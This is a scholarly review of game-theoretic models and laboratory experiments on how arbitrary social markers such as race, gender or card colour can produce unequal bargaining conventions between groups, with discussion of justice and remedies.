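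Suppose people sometimes mistake As for Bs but never Bs for As. An A who demands 7 from an apparent B then gets nothing if the other person is really an A, or is a B who has mistaken the A for a B and asks for 5. In two equal groups that mix at random, As do better to ask apparent Bs for 5 if people mistake As for Bs more than about 18% of the time. If people mistake Bs for As instead, the As lose much less, since they ask for 5 and get it. Bs gain from asking apparent As for 5 only if people mistake Bs for As more than about 43% of the time. An unequal convention therefore depends most on people recognising the favoured type.

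Kofi Bright and colleagues then asked which markers a powerful group would learn to use. They gave the weaker group two markers, which might stand for skin colour and height. The first always identified its members, while the second sometimes failed. Members of the powerful group could learn both which marker to use and what to demand. The less reliable the second marker was, the fewer of them used it. Discrimination did not fall, because they relied on the first marker instead. In similar simulations, powerful groups learned to prefer a marker that the weaker group could not change.

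Kofi Bright and colleagues use these results to support the theory of racial capitalism, which holds that racial hierarchy helped capitalism to survive and spread. Race, as colonial societies constructed it, is easy to see, hard to change and inherited. They argue that copying within a group can also represent children taking on their parents' category, though they did not model inheritance separately. On this account, the American "one-drop rule", which counted anyone with Black ancestry as Black, made an ambiguous marker reliable.

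The simulations support a narrower claim than the historical thesis. They show that people who profit from a convention will learn to rely on the better of two available markers. They do not show why race was available or that only race could serve as the marker. Kofi Bright and colleagues turn to historians to explain why race was available. They also imagine a society that sorts children by a test they can never retake, shows the scores to every employer, and gives the children of high scorers the best schools. In that society, test scores could play the role that race plays now.

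Allowing for more than two categories does not make conventions fairer. In a model that O'Connor built with Bright and Bruner, each agent belongs to several categories at once, as people have both a gender and a race. Agents who belonged to both a small group and a group with little power got significantly less from bargaining.

### Learning from one's own type

O'Connor notes that unequal conventions do not depend on people copying only their own type, since the agents of Axtell and colleagues reach them without copying anybody. In the simulation where 1% of copying between groups removed discrimination, agents copied tags along with demands. When markers are fixed instead, a B who imitates a successful A by demanding 7 from the other type meets As who also demand 7, and gets nothing. That B soon has a lower payoff than other Bs and so has a reason to switch back. Kofi Bright and colleagues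 likewise conclude that the ability to change tags is what prevents discrimination.

Copying one's own type is useful when the two types already behave differently, because a B learns more about dealing with As from other Bs than from As. When everyone behaves alike, it makes no difference whom one copies. In O'Connor's account of how gender emerged, men and women learn from their own gender and come to divide labour. The philosopher Daniel Saunders challenged this account by asking how people could have acquired the habit of copying their own gender before there was any division of labour to make it useful.

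According to O'Connor, Saunders answered with agent-based models in which learning from one's own gender and behaving differently by gender develop together, so neither has to come first. In a second, more general paper, he found that learning from people like oneself is most useful and most stable in games where the two sides have to do different things. O'Connor adds that bargaining is partly such a game, and suggests that unequal conventions, social categories and learning from one's own group may stabilise one another. If so, the assumption is partly a consequence of what the models set out to explain, though it is still unclear how often the three would arise together if none existed beforehand.

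### When people have to produce the resource

The basic Nash demand game cannot distinguish inequality from inequity, so Cochran and O'Connor added a stage of joint work. In their produce-and-partition game, each of two people first chooses to shirk, work or toil, which leaves them with 6, 5 or 4 units of free time. The project fails if both shirk, or if one shirks and the other works. Otherwise it yields 10 units, which they divide by playing the 4/5/6 game. Each person's payoff is their free time plus whatever they get from the division.

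Two types can settle on five kinds of convention. Cochran and O'Connor first ran replicator dynamics from 100 million random starting mixtures of strategies, where each strategy was one contribution and one demand. In a second version, a person's demand could depend on how much the partner had contributed. A third version also allowed this, and had ten agents make the best reply to a memory of ten encounters. The table shows how often each convention emerged.

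| Convention between the types | Payoffs | Fixed demands | Demands depend on partner's work | Ten agents with memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work and get 5 (equitable) | 10, 10 | 20.0% | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| One shirks and gets 4, the other toils and gets 6 (equitable) | 10, 10 | 11.4% | 3.0% | 17.1% |
| Both work, one gets 4 and the other 6 | 9, 11 | 16.6% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| One shirks, the other toils, both get 5 | 11, 9 | 33.4% | 46.2% | 22.0% |
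| One shirks and gets 6, the other toils and gets 4 | 12, 8 | 18.6% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| **All inequitable conventions** | | **68.6%** | **56.4%** | **48.5%** |

With fixed demands, more than two thirds of starting points led to inequity. There are nine stable patterns if we count separately which type takes which role, and six of them are inequitable, so equity was about as common as it would be if every pattern were equally likely. In the 4/5/6 game alone, equal division is one of three stable patterns, but Bruner found that it emerged nearly 60% of the time between equal groups. Adding a production stage removes most of that advantage because it gives the types a second thing to divide unequally.

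The result also held for other payoffs. Cochran and O'Connor tried a version in which toiling for a small share was worse than shirking, which removes the most inequitable convention. Equity still emerged in only about 31% of runs, and in 12% nearly everyone shirked and the project was never finished. Across all the payoffs they tried, equity never emerged in more than 44% of runs. Without types, 60% of populations ended up with everyone working and asking for half. In another 27%, everyone asked for half while some shirked and others toiled, but everyone earned the same on average.

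When people could see what their partners had done, unequal shares for equal work fell from 16.6% to 4.3% of cases, and the worst convention fell from 18.6% to 5.8%. But it became more common for one type to work while the other shirked and for both to get half. In the remaining 9% or so of cases, one type was divided between people who did more and asked for more and people who did less and asked for less. The other type always worked and asked for less from the harder workers, so these outcomes were fairly equitable.

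Seeing contributions helps so little because nothing in the game gives people a reason to reward them. Suppose all As shirk, all Bs toil, and both ask for 5. An A who sees that a B has toiled learns nothing new, because the marker already identifies the B as a toiler. A B who asks for 6 in return for that work still gets nothing, because the A asks for 5. Learners can use work to decide who gets more, but they can also use type, and Cochran and O'Connor's main point is that they have no reason to prefer one to the other.

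Real people often do have a reason to match rewards to work. Cochran and O'Connor cite psychological research in which people find inequity unpleasant and try to reduce it, but their agents have no such feelings. Their model shows that being able to observe work is not enough to make rewards match it, but not what would happen among people who cared whether they matched. The model gives the best support from a neutral start for O'Connor's stronger claim that inequity is the outcome to expect. Even here, though, the small groups of learners reached equity in slightly more than half of runs, and Cochran and O'Connor found that larger populations more often shared both work and rewards equally.

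### When people can refuse to work together

Someone who does most of the work might also leave the collaboration. In the second model in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, researchers each learn how much they contributed, then either publish together, which adds to the value of their work, or publish their parts separately. Readers of a joint paper cannot see who did what, so they have to judge from the order of the names and their prior expectations of each author.

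If readers expect each author to have done half the work, and collaboration adds 5% to its value, listing authors by seniority or alphabetically gives each 0.525 units of credit, ignoring the biases the model builds into readers' judgments. An author who did 60% of the work would get 0.6 alone, and so refuses to collaborate. Listing the main contributor first prevents some of these refusals but causes others. If readers assume that first authors did 60%, a second author who did 49% gets only 0.42 and refuses. On balance, rules that reflected contribution led to fewer failed collaborations. But both kinds of rule are stable in the model of how they arise, so a field can be stuck with one that ignores contribution.

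The right to refuse therefore limits how far credit can depart from contribution, and the limit depends on how much people gain by working together. With a gain of 5%, neither author will accept credit far below their contribution. In the produce-and-partition game, someone who toils for 4 units ends up with 8 but would have only 6 if both people shirked, so even the worst-treated person prefers to cooperate. The authorship model is less useful for explaining how inequity arises from a neutral start, because its junior and senior authors can differ in how much they are expected to contribute and how much they stand to lose.

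Rubin and O'Connor, in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, let researchers choose their partners as well as refuse them. They began with a convention under which a majority member working with a minority member got 6 and the minority member got 4, while pairs from the same group split equally. Each researcher could have only a limited number of collaborations, and both sides had to agree to a new one. Researchers who had reached their limit dropped their worst partner if they found a better one.

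At first, everyone accepted anyone as a collaborator, since some credit is better than none. Once their places were full, minority members replaced majority partners, who gave them 4, with other minority members, who gave them 5. The majority members who lost their partners could find new ones only within the majority. If the minority was large enough to fill its members' places, at least 95% of collaborations ended up within groups. Hardly anyone still got 4, but only because the two groups now rarely worked together.

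This changes if some collaborations produce more credit than others. In the table, an established researcher and a newer one always split their joint credit 60 to 40. The first column shows how much credit two established researchers, a mixed pair and two newer researchers produce.

| Credit produced | Established researcher: own group or mixed | Newer researcher: own group or mixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
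| 10, 10, 10 | 5 or 6 | 5 or 4 | Newer researchers refuse |
| 15, 12, 10 | 7.5 or 7.2 | 5 or 4.8 | Both refuse |
| 15, 14, 10 | 7.5 or 8.4 | 5 or 5.6 | Both prefer mixed pairs |
| 18, 13, 10 | 9 or 7.8 | 5 or 5.2 | Established researchers refuse |

In the third row, newer researchers accept the smaller share because the total is larger. Rubin and O'Connor compare this to professors working with graduate students. Newer researchers also accept the smaller share if mixed teams do better work or if funders favour such teams. These incentives bring the groups back together, but they also restore the unequal split, and the better-treated group gains more from them.

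In a final version, demands and collaborations changed at the same time, starting from random demands and no collaborations. People dropped unfair partners and kept fair ones. Most networks became partly segregated, with some majority members demanding High from the minority and others treating it fairly. Majority members who demanded High and lost all their minority partners had no occasion to change that demand, so they kept it.

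The result depends on the assumption that people must bargain with whomever they meet. If they can find equally good partners in their own group, an unequal convention tends to drive the groups apart. This is much less likely with housework than with science, because most marriages are between a man and a woman.

### Unequal shares without types

The models above produce unequal groups only when agents have types, but they don't show that types are necessary for unequal shares. *Structural Inequality in Collaboration Networks* (Ventura 2022) models 100 agents without type markers. They differ only in their positions in a network where, as in real science, a few have many collaborators and most have one or two. Each agent makes the same demand of all its collaborators and occasionally switches to whichever demand would have done best against their latest demands.

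When every agent had five collaborators, everyone came to demand half (Medium). In the uneven network, where some agents had more collaborators than others, about 72% demanded Medium, 19% Low and 9% High when the possible demands were 1, 5 and 9 out of 10. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, only 35% demanded Medium, while 25% demanded Low and 40% High.

Whether well-connected or poorly connected agents got the larger share depended on the sizes of the possible demands. If an agent has one collaborator, who at first is equally likely to demand Low, Medium or High, each demand has a one in three chance of being the agent's best reply. An agent with five collaborators faces a mixture of demands. In the game with demands of 1, 5 and 9, Low is the best reply to that mixture only about 2.5% of the time, so well-connected agents tended to demand more and their poorly connected partners demanded less. In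 the 4/5/6 game, Low is the best reply about 85% of the time, and the well-connected agents demanded less. Ventura found the same reversal when he ran the model on two real co-author networks, one in physics and one centred on the mathematician Paul Erdős.

One of Ventura's measures makes the effect look larger than it is. He measures inequality in total payoffs with a Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. The index is about 0.52 when the Low demand is 1 and 0.4 when it is 4 (the 4/5/6 game). But he adds up each agent's payoffs from all its collaborations, so an agent with ten partners would earn ten times as much as an agent with one even if everyone split equally. In a large network grown by his method, the number of partners alone has a Gini index of about 0.42. The inequality in total payoffs in the 4/5/6 game therefore comes mostly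 from how many collaborators agents have. The number of agents that stop demanding half is better evidence of unequal bargaining.

Ventura also kept the network fixed and did not let agents make different demands of different collaborators. Even so, his result, the ring of Oliveira's agents and the patches on Weisbuch's grid together show that unequal shares can arise without social types. Types explain why the people who get less belong to the same visible group and why strangers treat them alike.

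Network position can also produce a gap between groups, if one group is less well connected. Ventura cites evidence that female scientists have fewer collaborators than their male colleagues. In his model, women in a field where the possible shares are very unequal would then get worse bargains on average, even if nobody took gender into account. A difference in average shares between men and women is therefore not enough to show that people follow a convention about gender. To show that, one would need to know whether the same person makes different offers to a woman and a man who have the same number of collaborators, the same fallback and the same contribution.

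## What experiments show and what the models explain

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to find a woman and a man with the same fallback, contribution and number of collaborators. Experimenters can make participants equal in all these respects. They can also group people by an arbitrary marker, such as the colour of a card, which is close to what a social type is in the models.

### Bargaining without labels

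Experimenters have found since the 1970s that two people bargaining from identical positions in a laboratory nearly always split the money equally. An exactly equal split seems to matter more than a roughly fair one. In a 2001 experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues, one person proposed a division that another could only accept or reject. The proposer could demand either 85% of the money or a smaller share, which was 45%, 50% or 55% depending on the version of the game. Proposers demanded 85% much less often when the smaller share was exactly 50%.

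Equal splits in experiments fit the view that equal division evolves, but they provide little evidence about how it evolves. Subjects have been halving things since childhood, so an hour-long experiment mostly measures a habit they already had.

The view that unequal shares follow unequal power makes a more precise prediction. Under Nash's solution, an extra pound of fallback should raise a player's share by 50p, and an extra pound of the opponent's fallback should lower it by 50p, so the sizes of the two effects add up to £1. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, measured how far people fall short of this prediction. In their experiment, 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen bargained in pairs over £10 in each of five rounds. Before each bargain, both players spent five minutes converting letters into numbers, and each correct word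 added 15p to their fallback. One player got shorter words, so the fallbacks usually differed, averaging about £4.30 and £2.60.

Half the subjects played the Nash demand game, and the other half had two minutes to exchange offers on a screen. The table shows the sum of the two effects, which should be 1 in every cell.

| | Nash demand game | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Both fallbacks below £5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
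| One fallback above £5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Subjects came close to the prediction only in the bottom right cell, where the margin of error included 1. In the Nash demand game, the better-placed player had a fallback about £1.80 higher than the opponent's but asked for only about 80p more. When both fallbacks were below £5, 54% of agreements in that game were exact equal splits. This fell to 5% when one fallback was above £5, because an equal split would have left that player worse off than no deal.

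People therefore split equally until half was less than one of them would get without a deal. This looks more like a convention than Nash's solution, under which every extra pound in a person's fallback should shift the split a little. In the 3/5/7 game, equal division also survives any fallback below 5 and disappears above it. But the subjects probably brought this convention with them, since five rounds leave little time to learn one.

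### Colours drawn at random

*Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination* (Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis, 2002) provides the most direct evidence on types. Its 640 subjects, mostly students at the University of Sydney, played hawk-dove for Australian dollars in 32 sessions of 16 to 26 people. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got $2 and the dove got nothing. Two doves got $1 each, and two hawks lost $2 each. In 24 sessions, an instructor shuffled red and blue cards in full view, and everyone picked one without seeing its colour. The instructions never mentioned colours, but in each round players saw their opponent's colour on the screen, and afterwards they saw how the reds and the blues had each behaved.

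In 16 of the coloured sessions, subjects began with 32 rounds of hawk-dove. A convention formed in 15 of these sessions, after about 16 rounds on average. When the two colours met, one mostly played hawk and the other mostly played dove. Blue had the advantage in nine sessions and red in six, which is about what chance would produce.

Players chose hawk about as often with colours (47% of the time) as without (49%). But colours changed who chose hawk against whom, so two hawks met in 21% of encounters instead of 29%. This is the symmetry-breaking that O'Connor describes, and it happened among human players within an hour.

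*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2010) reports a similar result from changing only who met whom. Subjects played hawk-dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time. As a single population, they settled close to the stable mixture of hawks and doves. When the same people formed two populations, each playing only against the other, one population moved towards hawk and the other towards dove.

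Hawk-dove has no stable equal outcome, however, so neither experiment could show division by type replacing equal division. The closest test was a second game that Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis also had every subject play for 32 rounds. It added a third, cooperative option that paid each player $3 if both chose it. But a hawk who met a cooperator earned $4 while the cooperator lost $1, and cooperating was never the best reply to any choice by the other player.

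Eight coloured sessions began with this second game, and a convention formed in only one of them. The extra option did not produce fair outcomes either, since both players cooperated in about 7% of encounters and both played hawk in 30%. The order of the games also affected the results. When these subjects then played ordinary hawk-dove, a convention formed in four of eight sessions, compared with 15 of 16 when hawk-dove came first.

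The second game also revealed something the models leave out. The table covers the last 11 rounds of that game. The first three rows come from the 16 sessions in which one colour gained an advantage. The remaining encounters in each row ended in other combinations.

| Who met | Both hawks | Hawk and dove | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members of the favoured colour | 51% | 9% | 4% |
| Two members of the other colour | 2% | 4% | 90% |
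| One of each | 8% | 81% | Under 1% |
| Any two players, sessions without a convention | 22% | 6% | 8% |

Players disadvantaged by the convention treated each other far better than favoured players did. This could not happen in the model of Axtell and colleagues, where agents keep a separate memory for each type. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that the two groups came to hold different ideas of what they were entitled to. Favoured players cooperated only 5% of the time when they expected their opponent to cooperate, while disadvantaged players did so 98% of the time. A feeling of common fate among the disadvantaged could also explain the difference, and the two researchers regard their own account as only suggestive.

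Some of the significance tests treat thousands of individual choices as independent, although players in the same session influence one another. Counting sessions avoids this problem, and 15 of 16 sessions compared with one of eight is a large difference.

### A minority of two

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested whether a minority concedes more because its members gain experience of the other side faster. They divided 112 people into 14 groups of eight, each with a majority of six and a minority of two. Over 100 rounds, minority members bargained in every round and majority members in about one round in three, always with someone from the other side. Each person could demand 4 or 6 out of 10. The researchers left out the equal demand of 5 because they expected people's preference for fairness to hide the effect.

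In the first 20 rounds, the minority and the majority demanded Low about equally often. In the last 20, the minority demanded Low 69% of the time and the majority 50%. At those rates, a majority member would earn about 4.1 per encounter and a minority member about 3.7. Sessions varied widely. In one, the minority always demanded Low at the end and the majority almost never did, while in another the majority demanded Low much more often than the minority.

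The reported p-value of 0.04 for the final difference matches a one-sided test. The average gap is 1.9 standard errors from zero, so a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive and calculate that their experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Majority members did not fully exploit the minority, perhaps because they disliked taking more or because Low was the safer choice.

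The subjects did not know that there were two groups, so the experiment is a clean test of learning speed, but they could not treat anyone as a member of a type.

### Newer tests with arbitrary groups

Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger (2024), in *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*, ran a longer experiment with visible groups. They divided 416 students at the University of Nottingham into 30 small societies, each with a green and a yellow group of about seven people. Students drew coloured balls to determine their group. In each of 100 periods, every student met a random member of the other group, and both chose one of two actions. They earned unequal amounts if their actions differed and nothing if they matched.

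In 18 societies, the two actions paid 75 and 50 for the first 50 periods. In 16 of these, one colour specialised in the better-paid action and the other in the worse-paid one, and neither colour was more likely to come out ahead. By then, the disadvantaged group was earning 71% as much as the advantaged one. In the other 12 societies, the actions paid 100 and 25, and specialisation was much weaker. Barr and colleagues measure specialisation by the difference between the proportions of the two groups that choose the better-paid action, which is 1 when the groups have fully specialised. Near period 50, this difference was 0.81 in the societies with mild inequality and 0.45 in those with severe inequality. They attribute the weaker specialisation to people's dislike of ending up behind.

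Children seem to dislike inequality between groups by the age of eight. Berger, Vogt and Efferson (2021), in *Pre-existing fairness concerns restrict the cultural evolution and generalization of inequitable norms*, randomly sorted 326 Swiss children into triangles and circles and had them play a simple bargaining game for 12 periods. The experimenters first suggested a way to play. Children followed the suggestion readily when it treated the groups equally, and less consistently when it favoured one group. Their inconsistency reduced inequality, but it also caused more pairs to fail to agree. Afterwards, each child divided money between a triangle and a circle. The eight- and nine-year-olds gave more to the group that had done worse, while the five- and six-year-olds did not. Because the experimenters proposed the unequal arrangement, the study tested whether children would accept one, not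 whether one would arise without a suggestion.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that people use arbitrary labels to settle who gives way when someone must. None of them had two visibly marked groups play the full Nash demand game, with Low, Medium and High all available. That experiment would directly test the view that equal division evolves against the view that types alone produce inequity. Unmarked pairs strongly favor an exact half split, which suggests that student subjects would mostly share equally, at least at first.

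### What could happen and what did

The convention that formed among students with coloured cards shows that a label can be enough to produce unequal shares, but not that a label was enough in any actual society. Mohseni and colleagues likewise say that group size may contribute to real inequity but cannot explain any particular case on its own.

The main objection to the models is that we already know where much real inequality came from. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills describes white supremacy as a political system that Europeans built through conquest, slavery and colonial law. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Pateman argues that the free and equal men of classical social contract theory already held authority over women, and that marriage law upheld it. On her account, an agreement to marry or to take a job also gives one person the right to command the other. In the Nash demand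 game, the players only divide a resource, and neither gains authority over the other.

The basic model also includes neither force nor law, whereas slave codes lasted because armed people punished those who defied them. Amadae and Watts's model comes closer to including force, since bargaining can turn into damaging fights, but neither group can write rules for the other.

The defence is that the models are meant to answer a different question, which is whether two groups could still fall into an unequal convention if conquest had never happened or all prejudice ended tomorrow. If they could, removing force and prejudice would not guarantee equality. The models leave out the worst causes of inequality to show how little is needed to produce it. Among the reviewers of O'Connor's book, Watkins and Smead lean towards the objection, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews leans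 towards the defence.

However, a cause can be sufficient without being common. Most of Torsell's pairs shared equally from a neutral start, as do most unmarked pairs in laboratories.

If a convention arose by chance, we would expect it to favour different groups in different places. The convention favoured red in some of the Sydney sessions and blue in others. Berger and colleagues describe a similar pattern in sharecropping. In some regions tenant farmers keep a third of the harvest and landowners two thirds, while in others the shares are reversed. Within a region the terms are often uniform, as we would expect of an arbitrary convention, even though owners of more fertile land could hold out for more.

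Chance alone does not seem to explain gender inequality. If it did, women would have the advantage in about half of all societies, but men have held it in the great majority. Something else must have favoured men, and unequal fallbacks, violence and law are all possible causes. Chance also explains little about the societies that European powers colonised, where the people with the armies came out ahead.

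The models do better at explaining why inequality outlasts its causes. Barr and colleagues found experimental support for this. After period 50, they changed the payoffs in some societies from 75 and 50 to 100 and 25 in a single step. By the last 30 periods, the specialisation gap in these societies was back to 0.74, compared with only 0.45 in societies that had faced 100 and 25 from the beginning. People used to a mild inequality went on to follow a severe one, which groups that started with it largely failed to settle into. A convention that began with conquest could persist in the same way after the conquerors had gone.

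### Fair steps and group disadvantage

The models are also relevant to a dispute about justice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether a distribution is just depends on its history. In his view, if people acquired and exchanged their holdings justly, the resulting distribution is just, whatever pattern it forms.

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a worry about this in 1978. Suppose that white people trade with a minority only on very unfavourable terms, perhaps by agreement, or perhaps because each of them happens to have decided to. "Are we to say that the results are just?" he asked. Arrow simply supposed that the members of the dominant group would act alike. Mohseni and colleagues argue that the models supply the reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

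1. Two people produce something together, so neither has taken it from anyone.
2. They divide it by a bargain that both accept and that leaves both better off than no deal.
3. Everyone learns from experience which demands pay, without any bias against the other group.
4. The members of one group may nevertheless end up with less, only because of the group they belong to.
5. So anyone who judges distributions by their history alone must accept that race or gender can justly determine what people get.

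The second step also meets Nozick's own condition that people must not leave others worse off than they were. Mohseni and colleagues make a stronger claim than the fourth step requires, that such inequity will probably emerge wherever people recognise social categories. The evidence from neutral starts does not support that claim. But Nozick's theory must still determine whether the outcome is just in the cases where inequity does emerge, however rare.

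The strongest reply is to accept the conclusion. Nozick held that free exchange will upset any pattern, including an equal one, and that only constant interference could preserve it. On this view, a person who gets 3 units because nobody will settle for less than 7 is unlucky, but nobody owed that person 5. Mohseni and colleagues concede that committed libertarians may not be persuaded.

This reply is stronger than it first appears, because it doesn't require anyone to approve of actual racial inequality. Nozick's theory includes a principle of rectification, which calls for redress where people gained their holdings by force or fraud, as they plainly did through conquest and slavery. So the more weight one gives to Mills's history, the less the argument from the models matters for judging existing inequality, since Nozick could already condemn it. The argument would still apply after full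 redress, because bargaining could make the groups unequal again and Nozick would have no objection.

Another response is to reject the second step. An A who asks Bs for 7 and fellow As for 5, when all have the same claim, treats people differently because of a marker. Under laws against discrimination in pay and housing, this is a wrong in itself, even when both sides sign the contract. On that view, justice can still depend on history, because the history that led to the unequal shares included this wrong. The drawback is that this response limits people's freedom to set their own terms, the freedom Nozick most wanted to protect.

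### Remedies

In the models, an unequal convention ends when enough people change their demands at about the same time. The Nottingham experiment partly tests this. When Barr and colleagues widened the gap in pay after period 50, members of the disadvantaged group were the first to stop following the convention. Members of the advantaged group rarely changed until about 60% of the disadvantaged had done so, and then they changed quickly. Earlier experiments also found similar tipping points, but in situations where everyone stood to gain from the change.

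In half of the 16 societies that had formed a convention, the two colours swapped places at some point, though most of those in which the gap kept widening then fell into disorder. No agreement in the game paid both sides equally, so the groups could only have equalised their earnings by taking turns at the better-paid action, which is very hard to arrange when partners change every period. The experiment therefore supports the claim that change takes many people acting at once, but it cannot show that a mass refusal would lead to equal division. The subjects also could not talk to one another, as people can through trade unions and civil rights organisations.

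A second implication is that narrowing differences in power should make shares more equal. Anbarci and Feltovich's results support this for individuals, but the effect is small. When the gap between two players' fallbacks shrinks by £1, Nash's solution shifts 50p from the stronger player to the weaker. In the Nash demand game, with both fallbacks below half the amount being divided, their subjects shifted only about 14p. None of the experiments here changed a whole group's fallback and then observed which convention formed.

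Reducing the gap in rewards may strengthen the convention itself. In six of the Nottingham societies, the payoffs went from 100 and 25 to 75 and 50 halfway through. This doubled the reward for the disadvantaged action, but the groups also specialised more consistently. The measure of specialisation rose by 0.21, compared with 0.10 in societies where nothing changed. The difference between the two rises could be due to chance, but its direction fits the models, in which a mild inequity is harder to dislodge than an extreme one.

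The third implication is that persuasion alone does little. Mohseni and colleagues, like O'Connor, doubt that anti-bias training will be enough. None of the experiments here tried to persuade anyone, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In *On the social inappropriateness of discrimination*, Barr, Lane and Nosenzo (2017) had people divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider. Groups were defined either by nationality, British or Chinese, or by the colour of a ball drawn from a bag. Subjects thought it worse to discriminate by nationality than by ball colour, and they discriminated less by nationality.

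People's views about what is acceptable therefore seem to affect what they do, but the agents in the models have no such views. Because people share these views, a campaign to change them could be one way to bring about the simultaneous change in demands that the models require. Its success would depend on how many people it reached and whether they knew that others had changed their minds too.
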